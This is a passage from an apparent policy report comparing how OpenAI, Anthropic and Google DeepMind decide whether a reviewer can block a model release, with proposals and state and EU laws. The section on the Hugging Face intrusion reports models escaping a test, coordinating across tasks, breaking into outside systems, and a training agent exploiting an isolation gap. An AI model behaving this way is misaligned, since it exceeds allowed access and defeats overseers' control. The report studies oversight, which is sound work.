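The critics overlook some of the newer framework's strengths. It covers much smaller disasters than the older one and adds manipulation and loss of human control as separate categories of risk. It also refers to the older framework for details of who approves a deployment, so the advisory group keeps its role. Material changes to the new rules go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which oversees these risks for European purposes.

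Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not revised the older framework since April 2025, despite promising to review it at least once a year. The framework did not mention the new corporate structure or the committee's power to halt a release.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot".

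*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the model that did most of the work was an internal research model OpenAI did not plan to release. The Safety and Security Committee's clearest power, halting a release, therefore did not apply. The Preparedness Framework covers some internal systems, but its reviews depend mainly on a plan to deploy a model, and this one was still being tested. Reviewers need tests to find out how dangerous a model is, so someone also has to approve the tests. The Pentagon's rules on risk acceptance already cover tests.

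Not For Private Gain describes a series of warnings that began two months before the attack. AI agents working on supposedly separate tasks had been exchanging messages since 12 May, and a team at OpenAI noticed this that month but did not understand its significance. On 27 June, staff connected suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the cybersecurity tests three days later.

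After the attack, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI had software that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. The British Army's Ajax trials also went ahead without the instruments meant to measure the vibration.

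Staff seem to have decided to continue the test and then to restart it. There is no public sign that the advisory group or the board committee took part, or that anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. Even a committee with complete authority over internal tests could not have stopped this one without knowing about it.

The committee may also have lacked the people to find out for itself, since its members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Its agreements with the attorneys general entitle it to reasonable resources and personnel from the company. The committee may have had help that was not made public, and OpenAI could easily settle this by publishing the committee's budget and headcount.

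OpenAI responded more openly than the Ministry of Defence did over Ajax in 2020. It had the committee oversee the investigation and hired the security firm CrowdStrike to advise. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports. OpenAI's critics acknowledge that models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems, but consider OpenAI's case the most serious.

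### Two pauses in training

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped some training of its newest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. Its next model, Astra, looked likely to reach Critical capability in cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. This overhead is substantial because OpenAI is always short of computing power.

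OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model became as capable as Astra, and to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It did not keep the first promise. OpenAI restarted the big training run on 28 August, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* declared Astra the company's first Critical model. *Not For Private Gain* found that the framework still contained no standard for protecting such a model and accused the company of improvising.

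It is less clear whether OpenAI broke the second promise. The company announced specific safeguards for Astra, including isolated testing, restricted network access and extra monitoring, and these arguably met the requirement. But OpenAI's leaders make the final decisions under the framework, so they could resolve the doubt in favour of continuing.

The second pause began on 20 September, after an agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person started looking into it three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers. It has since built a central control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds.

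Public accounts attribute both pauses to the company and credit neither committee. Both pauses were costly, and OpenAI decided on the second much faster than the Army decided to stop using Ajax. Managers who choose a pause can also end it when they choose, as with the training delay that Anthropic's chief executive announced in November. An independent committee would be more useful when managers want to carry on.

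### The preparedness team and the new reviews

The advisory group depends on other staff to run tests and write reports. In August the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team, which assessed models for catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The two accounts might describe the same reorganisation, since a company can move most of a team's work elsewhere and keep the team's name. It would help to know who now runs the tests and who decides the testers' pay and promotion. If the testers work for managers who are trying to release the model, the advisory group may receive a more favourable report even though its own rules have not changed.

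On 18 November, OpenAI set out a stricter process in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The process divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Reviewers assess both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is not good enough, OpenAI may stop training or postpone the release.

The review before internal deployment is the biggest improvement. Even a model that OpenAI never releases would now face a review before employees could use it widely. Once staff use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI first tests whether the model tries to evade safety restrictions, and uses records of past programming work to see how it tends to behave. It then monitors all internal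 use of its frontier models.

It is still unclear who can block a model. The advisory group "may" check decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them, but the published summary does not identify anyone who must sign off on the model. The group has more authority over disclosing safety incidents than over releasing models. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose an incident, and the group has the final say if people disagree about whether to publish it.

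OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and feedback. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It admits that a rigorous case is harder to make for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

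Britain's Nimrod aircraft also had a safety case, which three organisations approved without reading it properly. OpenAI has made a better start on checking its own claims about isolation, although it designed the exercise and judged the results itself. It had its strongest models attack the barriers around its training systems by looking for ways to escape, reach the internet and communicate between separate tasks. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes what the models found and how the company strengthened its defences before resuming frontier training.

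### Dismissed staff and outside assessors

On 12 September Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access to OpenAI, similar to an employee's. The following month, it seems, the company dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, and Jasmine Wang had helped lead the safety case program. They and Mikita Balesni wrote in protest to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and others.

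In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking a story to the press about new models that would be harder to monitor. Korbak and Balesni say they dealt with outsiders as their jobs required, under rules that OpenAI was still writing. Wang says she accidentally opened a sensitive email because the IT department had failed to remove her access to an executive's account, and that she reported it within minutes.

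This is only their side, and an outsider cannot tell whether the dismissals were fair. But the three also warn that colleagues have become afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside experts. If that is true, it could weaken both committees, which rely on staff to tell them when something is wrong. The Preparedness Framework allows any employee to report a possible breach, but gives neither committee a say in whether safety staff keep their jobs.

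Korbak and colleagues also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR, but it did not. On 16 November the company named four groups, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, to a pilot program of assessors working inside OpenAI. The groups will evaluate how models behave, how well the safeguards work and whether the monitoring is reliable, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

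The program has rules on settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest, talking to employees and publishing results. The assessors evaluate models but do not approve releases, so they will depend on the company or its committees to act on a bad finding. They could still make an override much harder to hide if the publication rules allow them to report it.

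## Release decisions at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, requires two people to approve a release, while OpenAI requires one. The two are Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the company's safety framework. But the framework doesn't explicitly give any board committee the power to halt a release, which OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has several review councils, and its published rules don't make clear which of them decides.

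### Who signs at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework, sets the rules for these decisions. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, covers only the gravest dangers, such as threats to human existence. Anthropic must publish a risk report on its models every three to six months. Its specialists assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for weak points in the argument. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve the report and make the "ultimate determination" on any resulting plans to develop or release models.

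The specialists therefore only advise. If one of them thinks a model is too dangerous, Amodei and the officer receive the objection along with the rest of the internal feedback, and they may release the model anyway. The board sees the same feedback after they have decided.

The officer has more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, at least on paper. The job includes approving decisions to develop or deploy models, checking major contracts against the policy, and making sure safety work has enough resources. An officer who refused to sign could presumably hold up a release. But the policy has no procedure for resolving disagreements between the officer and the chief executive, and it gives the officer no fixed term or protection against dismissal.

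The officer clearly has the authority to interpret the policy alone, and the policy leaves much open to interpretation. For instance, risk reports must cover an internal model if Anthropic decides that the model's dangers "significantly exceed" those in an earlier report. By contrast, the US Navy's submarine program lists which valves fall inside its safety boundary, so a shipyard has much less room to argue about what the boundary covers.

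Anthropic's rules are weaker for internal deployment than for public release. The officer approves "relevant" deployments, which may include internal ones, but Anthropic does not have to publish anything before an internal deployment. Once it concludes that a model in internal use is significantly more dangerous than those it has already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. If staff start using a model on 1 March and the company reaches that conclusion on 20 March, the analysis is due on 19 April, after seven weeks of use. The next risk report must also explain how Anthropic made the deployment decision and whether it still looks reasonable, which is useful but comes after the model is already in use.

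Staff who think Anthropic has broken the policy can report it, anonymously if they prefer, to the officer or to an executive who does not work under the officer. Complaints about the officer's conduct must reach at least one director. Anthropic promises to investigate reports and to protect the people who make them from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those that investigators rejected, and hears promptly about any confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk.

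The soldiers who tested the Ajax armoured vehicle had nothing so direct. At least 200 Anthropic employees also see the complete risk report, so they can compare it with what they know. But the reporting system deals with breaches of the policy, and an unwise release would not be a breach if Amodei and the officer followed the procedure when they approved it.

### What the board and the trust can stop

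The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. The company set it up to balance profit against its public mission. The trust generally has the power to elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public. The safety policy gives the board and the trust these roles:

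| Decision | Who makes it | Part played by the board and the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a risk report and the release plans that follow from it | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Hear promptly afterwards |
| Approve a risk report that relies heavily on comparison with rivals | Chief executive and officer, then the board and the trust | Both must approve |
| Order an outside review of a risk report | The company | The trust can require one |
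| Choose the outside reviewers | The company | The board advises and the trust must approve |
| Change the policy | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and officer | The board consults the trust |

Anthropic comes closest to requiring approval from outside management when a release decision relies on comparisons with rivals. Amodei and the officer might think a model is dangerous but argue that releasing it would add little to the total danger because competitors already sell similar models. If that argument plays a major role in their decision, the board and the trust must both agree. Their agreement isn't required if Amodei and the officer consider the model safe enough in its own right.

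The policy does not specify who judges whether the comparison played a major role, so the same two people presumably decide. That would put them in a similar position to a Pentagon program manager whose own risk estimate determines whether a more senior official must sign.

The trust's power over directors is greater but harder to use. New directors could order a delay or dismiss Amodei, but replacing a board is a clumsy way to stop one model. Even then, a dismissal might not last, as OpenAI's directors found when they dismissed their chief executive. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and argues that the founders can overrule it if employees side with them.

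That seems fair, since the trust has no routine vote on releases. The founders also hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. Amodei sits on the board, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, chairs it.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic promised much more in its first policy, in 2023. The policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards each one needed. If the safeguards were not ready in time, the company would pause development and deployment, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

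Before Anthropic dropped the promise, a 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* already allowed temporary precautions in place of a full stop. If a model needed the stricter safeguards and they were not ready, the company would act promptly to reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and withdrew the pledge. It argued that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if careful companies stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic also argued that the careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.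 A board member wrote that the company preferred responding flexibly to binding itself in advance.

The argument has some force, because a company that pauses could lose customers to a less careful one. But Anthropic gave up the promise before it had to stop while a rival overtook it, a situation it admitted had "not yet arisen".

Anthropic now promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one can make a good case for safety, which Anthropic will then match. The first situation will seldom arise if, as Amodei wrote in November, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second requires Anthropic to know a great deal about its rivals' safeguards. Neither promise would require Anthropic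 to delay a model in a close race with one careless competitor.

Critics also reject the idea that a careful company does more good by staying in front. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race to lead the field causes others to race too. Amodei replies that a leading company can pull the others towards better practices, because they compete for the same staff and customers. He concedes that leading also speeds up the field. How much each effect matters is hard to measure, and it is probably the main disagreement between Anthropic and its critics.

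The change in February also showed that the original pledge was weak because Anthropic, which wrote it, could remove it. An April revision added that the company might pause in other circumstances, and in the current text Anthropic promises to "strongly consider" pausing, but management still makes the decision.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations to use in securing their software. The company restricted access because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

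The restriction shows that Anthropic will hold back a valuable product even when no law requires it, but it does not show that the safety policy required the restriction. The policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage their surroundings, and automated research. None covers hacking, and the log of revisions since April does not show that a hacking threshold was removed. Anthropic therefore appears to have acted for reasons its thresholds do not cover.

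Public accounts attribute the restriction to the company and do not credit the officer, the board or the trust. All three may have supported it, so the episode does not show whether a reviewer could hold back a model against management's wishes.

### The threshold for faster research

One of Anthropic's thresholds is meant to mark the point at which AI greatly speeds up the development of better AI. The company reaches it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also reaches the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would otherwise see, meaning two years' worth of improvement in one, as long as automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and the trend looks likely to accelerate further.

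This is difficult to measure, and Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July. The July version does not count steady overall progress, even if progress would be far slower without AI, because Anthropic reasoned that steady progress might continue without accelerating. Anthropic published both changes, but it was still revising a test that it also had to apply to itself.

Anthropic acknowledged in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

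METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the private version. It calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold when Anthropic assessed them in July.

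METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. Its staff worked there for more than eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the company's models for free. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up.

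The range was so wide that nobody could prove Anthropic had crossed the line in August, but its public wording concealed how close it was. That information also mattered to outsiders. In response to METR's estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Previously, even the forecaster in the group who expected the fastest progress had given only even odds of that happening before 2029.

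The public could not check most of the evidence behind METR's estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate worry when the subject is AI R&D acceleration. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

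Anthropic had kept even more control over an earlier assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It had the right to veto publication, but it did not use that right and made no redactions. By contrast, the Pentagon's testing director can send Congress a report that the Secretary of Defense may comment on but cannot change.

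On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's criticism five days earlier may have influenced the statement, but Anthropic did not credit it.

Crossing the threshold requires Anthropic to work on stronger security, keep comprehensive records of its AI development and look for signs of misbehaviour in its models, but it does not by itself stop anything. Anthropic must also get a full outside review of a risk report on such models if the public version leaves out important evidence. The reviewers can publish a damning opinion, but Amodei and the officer still make the decision. The policy also contains a much stricter standard that would protect models this capable even from malicious employees,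 including the chief executive. Anthropic recommends that standard for the whole industry but declines to commit to it alone.

### The delay announced on 30 November

Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November, Amodei announced in a second essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. He also paused the general release of new frontier models until the company's filters against misuse improved.

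*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei describes the delay as something "we recently decided". He wrote that no safety incident had prompted it and that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model. The passage does not mention a finding by the officer, the board or the trust. As with OpenAI's pauses earlier in the autumn, the public has only management's account of how the company decided.

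Anthropic has reassigned staff to support the delay. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. It might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Nolan also reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent after the announcement, so investors do not seem to have expected the delay to hurt the business much.

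Some readers on the forum LessWrong wondered whether Anthropic would have spent those weeks refining existing models anyway. Outsiders cannot rule that out without the original training schedule. But moving so many staff would be a lot of effort just to disguise a normal gap in training.

Amodei called a six-week delay in pretraining "very substantial" in a close race. An outside estimate by Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a computer model of AI progress and found that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is small because the company's other research continues while pretraining is paused. Lifland thinks the result is slightly too low, but even several times that figure would be far less than six weeks.

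Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. A six-week delay might erase a good part of Anthropic's lead over a rival while barely affecting when dangerous AI arrives. The delay could be worthwhile if it lets engineers make the model harder to steal, a benefit Lifland's estimate does not include. But a delay would be a poor substitute for a block if the aim were to keep a dangerous capability from emerging.

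Anthropic's third step may have a larger effect. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up while progress accelerated, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same underlying model of progress and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two estimates share most of their assumptions, so they do not confirm each other.

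The fourteen-day wait is also the only one of the three steps that applies specifically to internal use. It would give reviewers some time with a new model before the model is used to help build its successor. But Amodei has not given any reviewer the right to extend the wait if they find a problem.

### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Under the February 2025 edition, a model that reached one needed a safety case, and a corporate governance body had to find the case adequate before general release. On paper, a late review would therefore delay the release.

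The framework did not specify who made that decision. It named three bodies that might approve the company's response to a dangerous model: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. It joined them with "and/or", so one council's approval might have been enough, or all three might have had to agree. It had no rule for disagreements between them.

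Other documents from 2025 suggest that the Responsibility and Safety Council had the authority to block releases. Google's technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models describes the council as reviewing test results and making release decisions. *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, a Google DeepMind post from that April, describes the AGI Safety Council as making recommendations, which would make it an advisory board. But Google DeepMind's chief operating officer co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, and one of the company's founders led the AGI Safety Council. Both councils were therefore led by people who also had reasons to want the company's models to succeed.

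The safety case requirement also depended on what counted as general release. In March 2025 Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model and published its first safety documentation weeks later. By Google's account the model had not reached a critical level, so the release did not break this rule. A more dangerous model could still reach many users under the "experimental" label. In September 2025 Google DeepMind closed a different gap by extending safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

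Google has not published the councils' votes or explained who can overrule them. Anthropic is more open about who decides, but it has not disclosed whether its officer has ever refused to sign, or whether the specialists advised against a release that went ahead. Each company could publish a yearly count of refusals and overrides without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

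## Proposals and laws for making a safety block binding

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote most of their rules on who can stop a release, and they can change most of them. The main exception is the power over releases that two state attorneys general secured for OpenAI's board committee. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would not promise to automatically hold back a model that had not passed independent safety tests, according to 張 (2026), *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*.

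Reformers have proposed several ways to give reviewers more power, both inside and outside companies. Governments have so far asked for less, mostly requiring companies to write safety rules and follow them.

### A board for internal deployment

Stix and colleagues propose two new groups to control internal deployment. A team of staff would test a new model before other employees could use it, set technical limits on access, and report to an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. The board would decide whether staff could use the model. If it approved the model, it would write a policy on who could use it and for what. For example, the policy might give security researchers full access and the sales team none.

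The board would keep its power to block a model after approving it. It could review each day's use, call in outside experts and rely on software that locks out anyone who breaks the policy.

Stix and colleagues prefer outside experts to employees as board members, because employees have more of a conflict of interest. But the company would appoint these experts, and they concede that the value of an external board depends on who can overrule or disband it, giving OpenAI's former directors as an example. For models that raise national security concerns, government officials could form the board instead, or an agency could "vet and veto" certain decisions.

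The board would also decide only after the team had tested the model, so it could not have stopped the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Auditors who report to the directors

Listed companies and banks commonly have internal auditors, who check whether the company's controls work and report directly to the board of directors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how this could work at an AI company. The auditors would not approve models, but they could tell the board directly if managers had overridden a safety committee or skipped a test.

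A company would have to decide what the auditors check, whether to employ them or hire a firm, how often they work and what they can see. Gomez and colleagues compare three subjects for an audit:

| Subject | Examples | How fast findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Dangerous abilities, reliability of filters | Fast | High | High |
| Surrounding systems | Access controls, monitoring, protection against theft | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
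| Governance | Release decisions, safety committees, controls on overrides | Slowly | Low | Low |

Governance is the cheapest subject to audit and the most relevant to a safety block. But an auditor who looked only at governance could confirm that the right people had signed without noticing that their evidence was poor. Auditors made much the same mistake when they praised the Nimrod team's safety management.

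Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining a chief auditor inside the company with specialists from outside. The company could keep its most sensitive information among employees and still get outside expertise. Scheduling audits is harder because major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit could come after three releases. They therefore recommend checking different subjects at different intervals.

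All of this comes from auditing standards and a comparison of options on paper, not a trial at an AI company, so the ratings in the table are informed opinions.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want outside auditors to examine internal deployment and safety decisions too, and to give directors their full, unredacted reports. They describe four levels of assurance and think the top two are not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, so a law that relied on audits today would have to accept that a determined company might fool them.

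### Ending the leaders' override at OpenAI

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a panel of seven outside experts to grade nine AI companies on safety. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI got a C. The index recommends that OpenAI "remove leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group", which would turn an advisory board into one that can block deployment.

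OpenAI could write the change down quickly, but it would be fragile by itself, because OpenAI's leaders appoint the group and could replace stubborn members within a year. An absolute veto would also leave no good remedy for a mistaken refusal, since the company would have to persuade the same members to change their minds or wait until they were replaced.

### Government vetting before release

In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) of the think tank Third Way argues that the government should require a safety review of the most powerful models and bar any that fail from the market. Sexton suggests two possible reviewers.

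One is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that already tests models when companies volunteer them. It could easily consult classified intelligence, but the White House could interfere with its decisions. Its budget is also only $15 million, and Sexton thinks it needs at least $100 million a year.

The other option is to license private auditors, called independent verification organisations, which might be quicker and better protected from political pressure. But the companies they judged would pay them, and QinetiQ had the same problem when it advised the Nimrod project team.

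The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would require independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model, even during development. This power would cover models a company never meant to release. But Sexton points out that nobody would have to decide before a model's public release whether to block it. The release would go ahead unless someone found the danger in time.

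AI companies disagree about how much power the government should have over model releases. In June OpenAI proposed a compulsory CAISI evaluation before public release of the most capable models. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model, and the company could release it if CAISI missed the deadline. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) objects that this rule would be weakest when the agency was busiest, and suggests a temporary extension instead. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse deployments that fail its tests.

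A government rule, unlike an internal veto, would also bind Anthropic's American competitors. This may explain Anthropic's position, even though its own specialists can only advise.

Congress has adopted none of these plans. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. An earlier draft law would also have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Khan warns that if Congress overrides state laws before federal evaluators are ready, companies could for a time face neither state laws nor federal evaluation.

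### What the law requires in late 2026

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The main duties in both laws apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Illinois has also passed a law in this field.

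The European Union has a voluntary code of practice that companies can sign to help show they comply with its AI Act. One chapter covers safety and security.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it demand a reviewer who can block? | No | No | No, but the company must judge the risks acceptable before it proceeds |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Adopt a safety framework, give it to the EU's AI Office and follow it |
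| Internal use | The framework must cover it, and the state gets regular risk summaries | The same | Risk assessment continues throughout a model's life, but the Act mainly covers models on the EU market |
| Staff who report | Protects staff who work on safety risks | No protection of its own, so general employment law applies | Signatories promise not to retaliate against staff who go to the AI Office |
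| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None in the code, but AI Act fines reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under California's SB 53, a company's framework must describe how the company reviews a model's risks and safeguards when it decides to release the model or "use it extensively internally" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law does not specify who does the review, so a framework under which the chief executive makes every decision could comply.

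A company that wrote a reviewer's veto into its framework would have a legal duty to respect it. This is probably the easiest way to create a binding block today. But the company can amend the framework, and it has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so it might be able to drop the veto and release the model before explaining why.

The EU code moves towards stronger oversight inside the company. As Gomez and colleagues explain, signatories must assign responsibility for checking that their risk management works, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The company can still choose who does the checking.

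The first public dispute over SB 53 depended on the wording of a company's own rules. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it rated High for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work alone for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It said its tests and expert judgments, including the Safety Advisory Group's, had found the model could not.

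OpenAI admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". California's attorney general would not say whether an investigation was under way. Settling the matter might require a court to decide how independently the model can work, which OpenAI has no definitive way to measure. A rule requiring a named reviewer's signature would be much easier to enforce, because investigators could ask to see the signature.

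Both states require companies to send them summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally, normally every three months. In California, a company can choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the state, but in New York the regulator must agree to any change, according to the amended bill published by the New York State Senate. The summaries are exempt from public records laws. Companies don't need approval from either state before their staff use a model.

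Companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The definition is narrow, so an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would probably count only if the models had deceived their developer to get around its controls and materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

California gives staff the clearest protection. An analysis by the California Legislature describes "enhanced whistleblower protections", and BillTrack50 notes that large companies must give staff an anonymous internal way to report dangers. These rules help an employee who reveals that a company has ignored its reviewers, but they do less for a reviewer whose managers quietly overrule her in a way the framework allows.

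The state penalties are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that New York's main duties cover, and a much larger company could easily decide that an early release was worth the fine. The EU's maximum fine rises with turnover, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million.

New York has one complete block: a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has registered and paid its share of the regulator's costs. This rule doesn't stop a company that has met those conditions from deploying a dangerous model, but it does help fund the regulator. The state's attorney general also announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

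*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, defends starting with transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against writing test scores into law, but a less persuasive one against specifying in law who must sign off on a deployment, since a company's decision-making changes far more slowly than its models.

### The directive against Claude Fable 5

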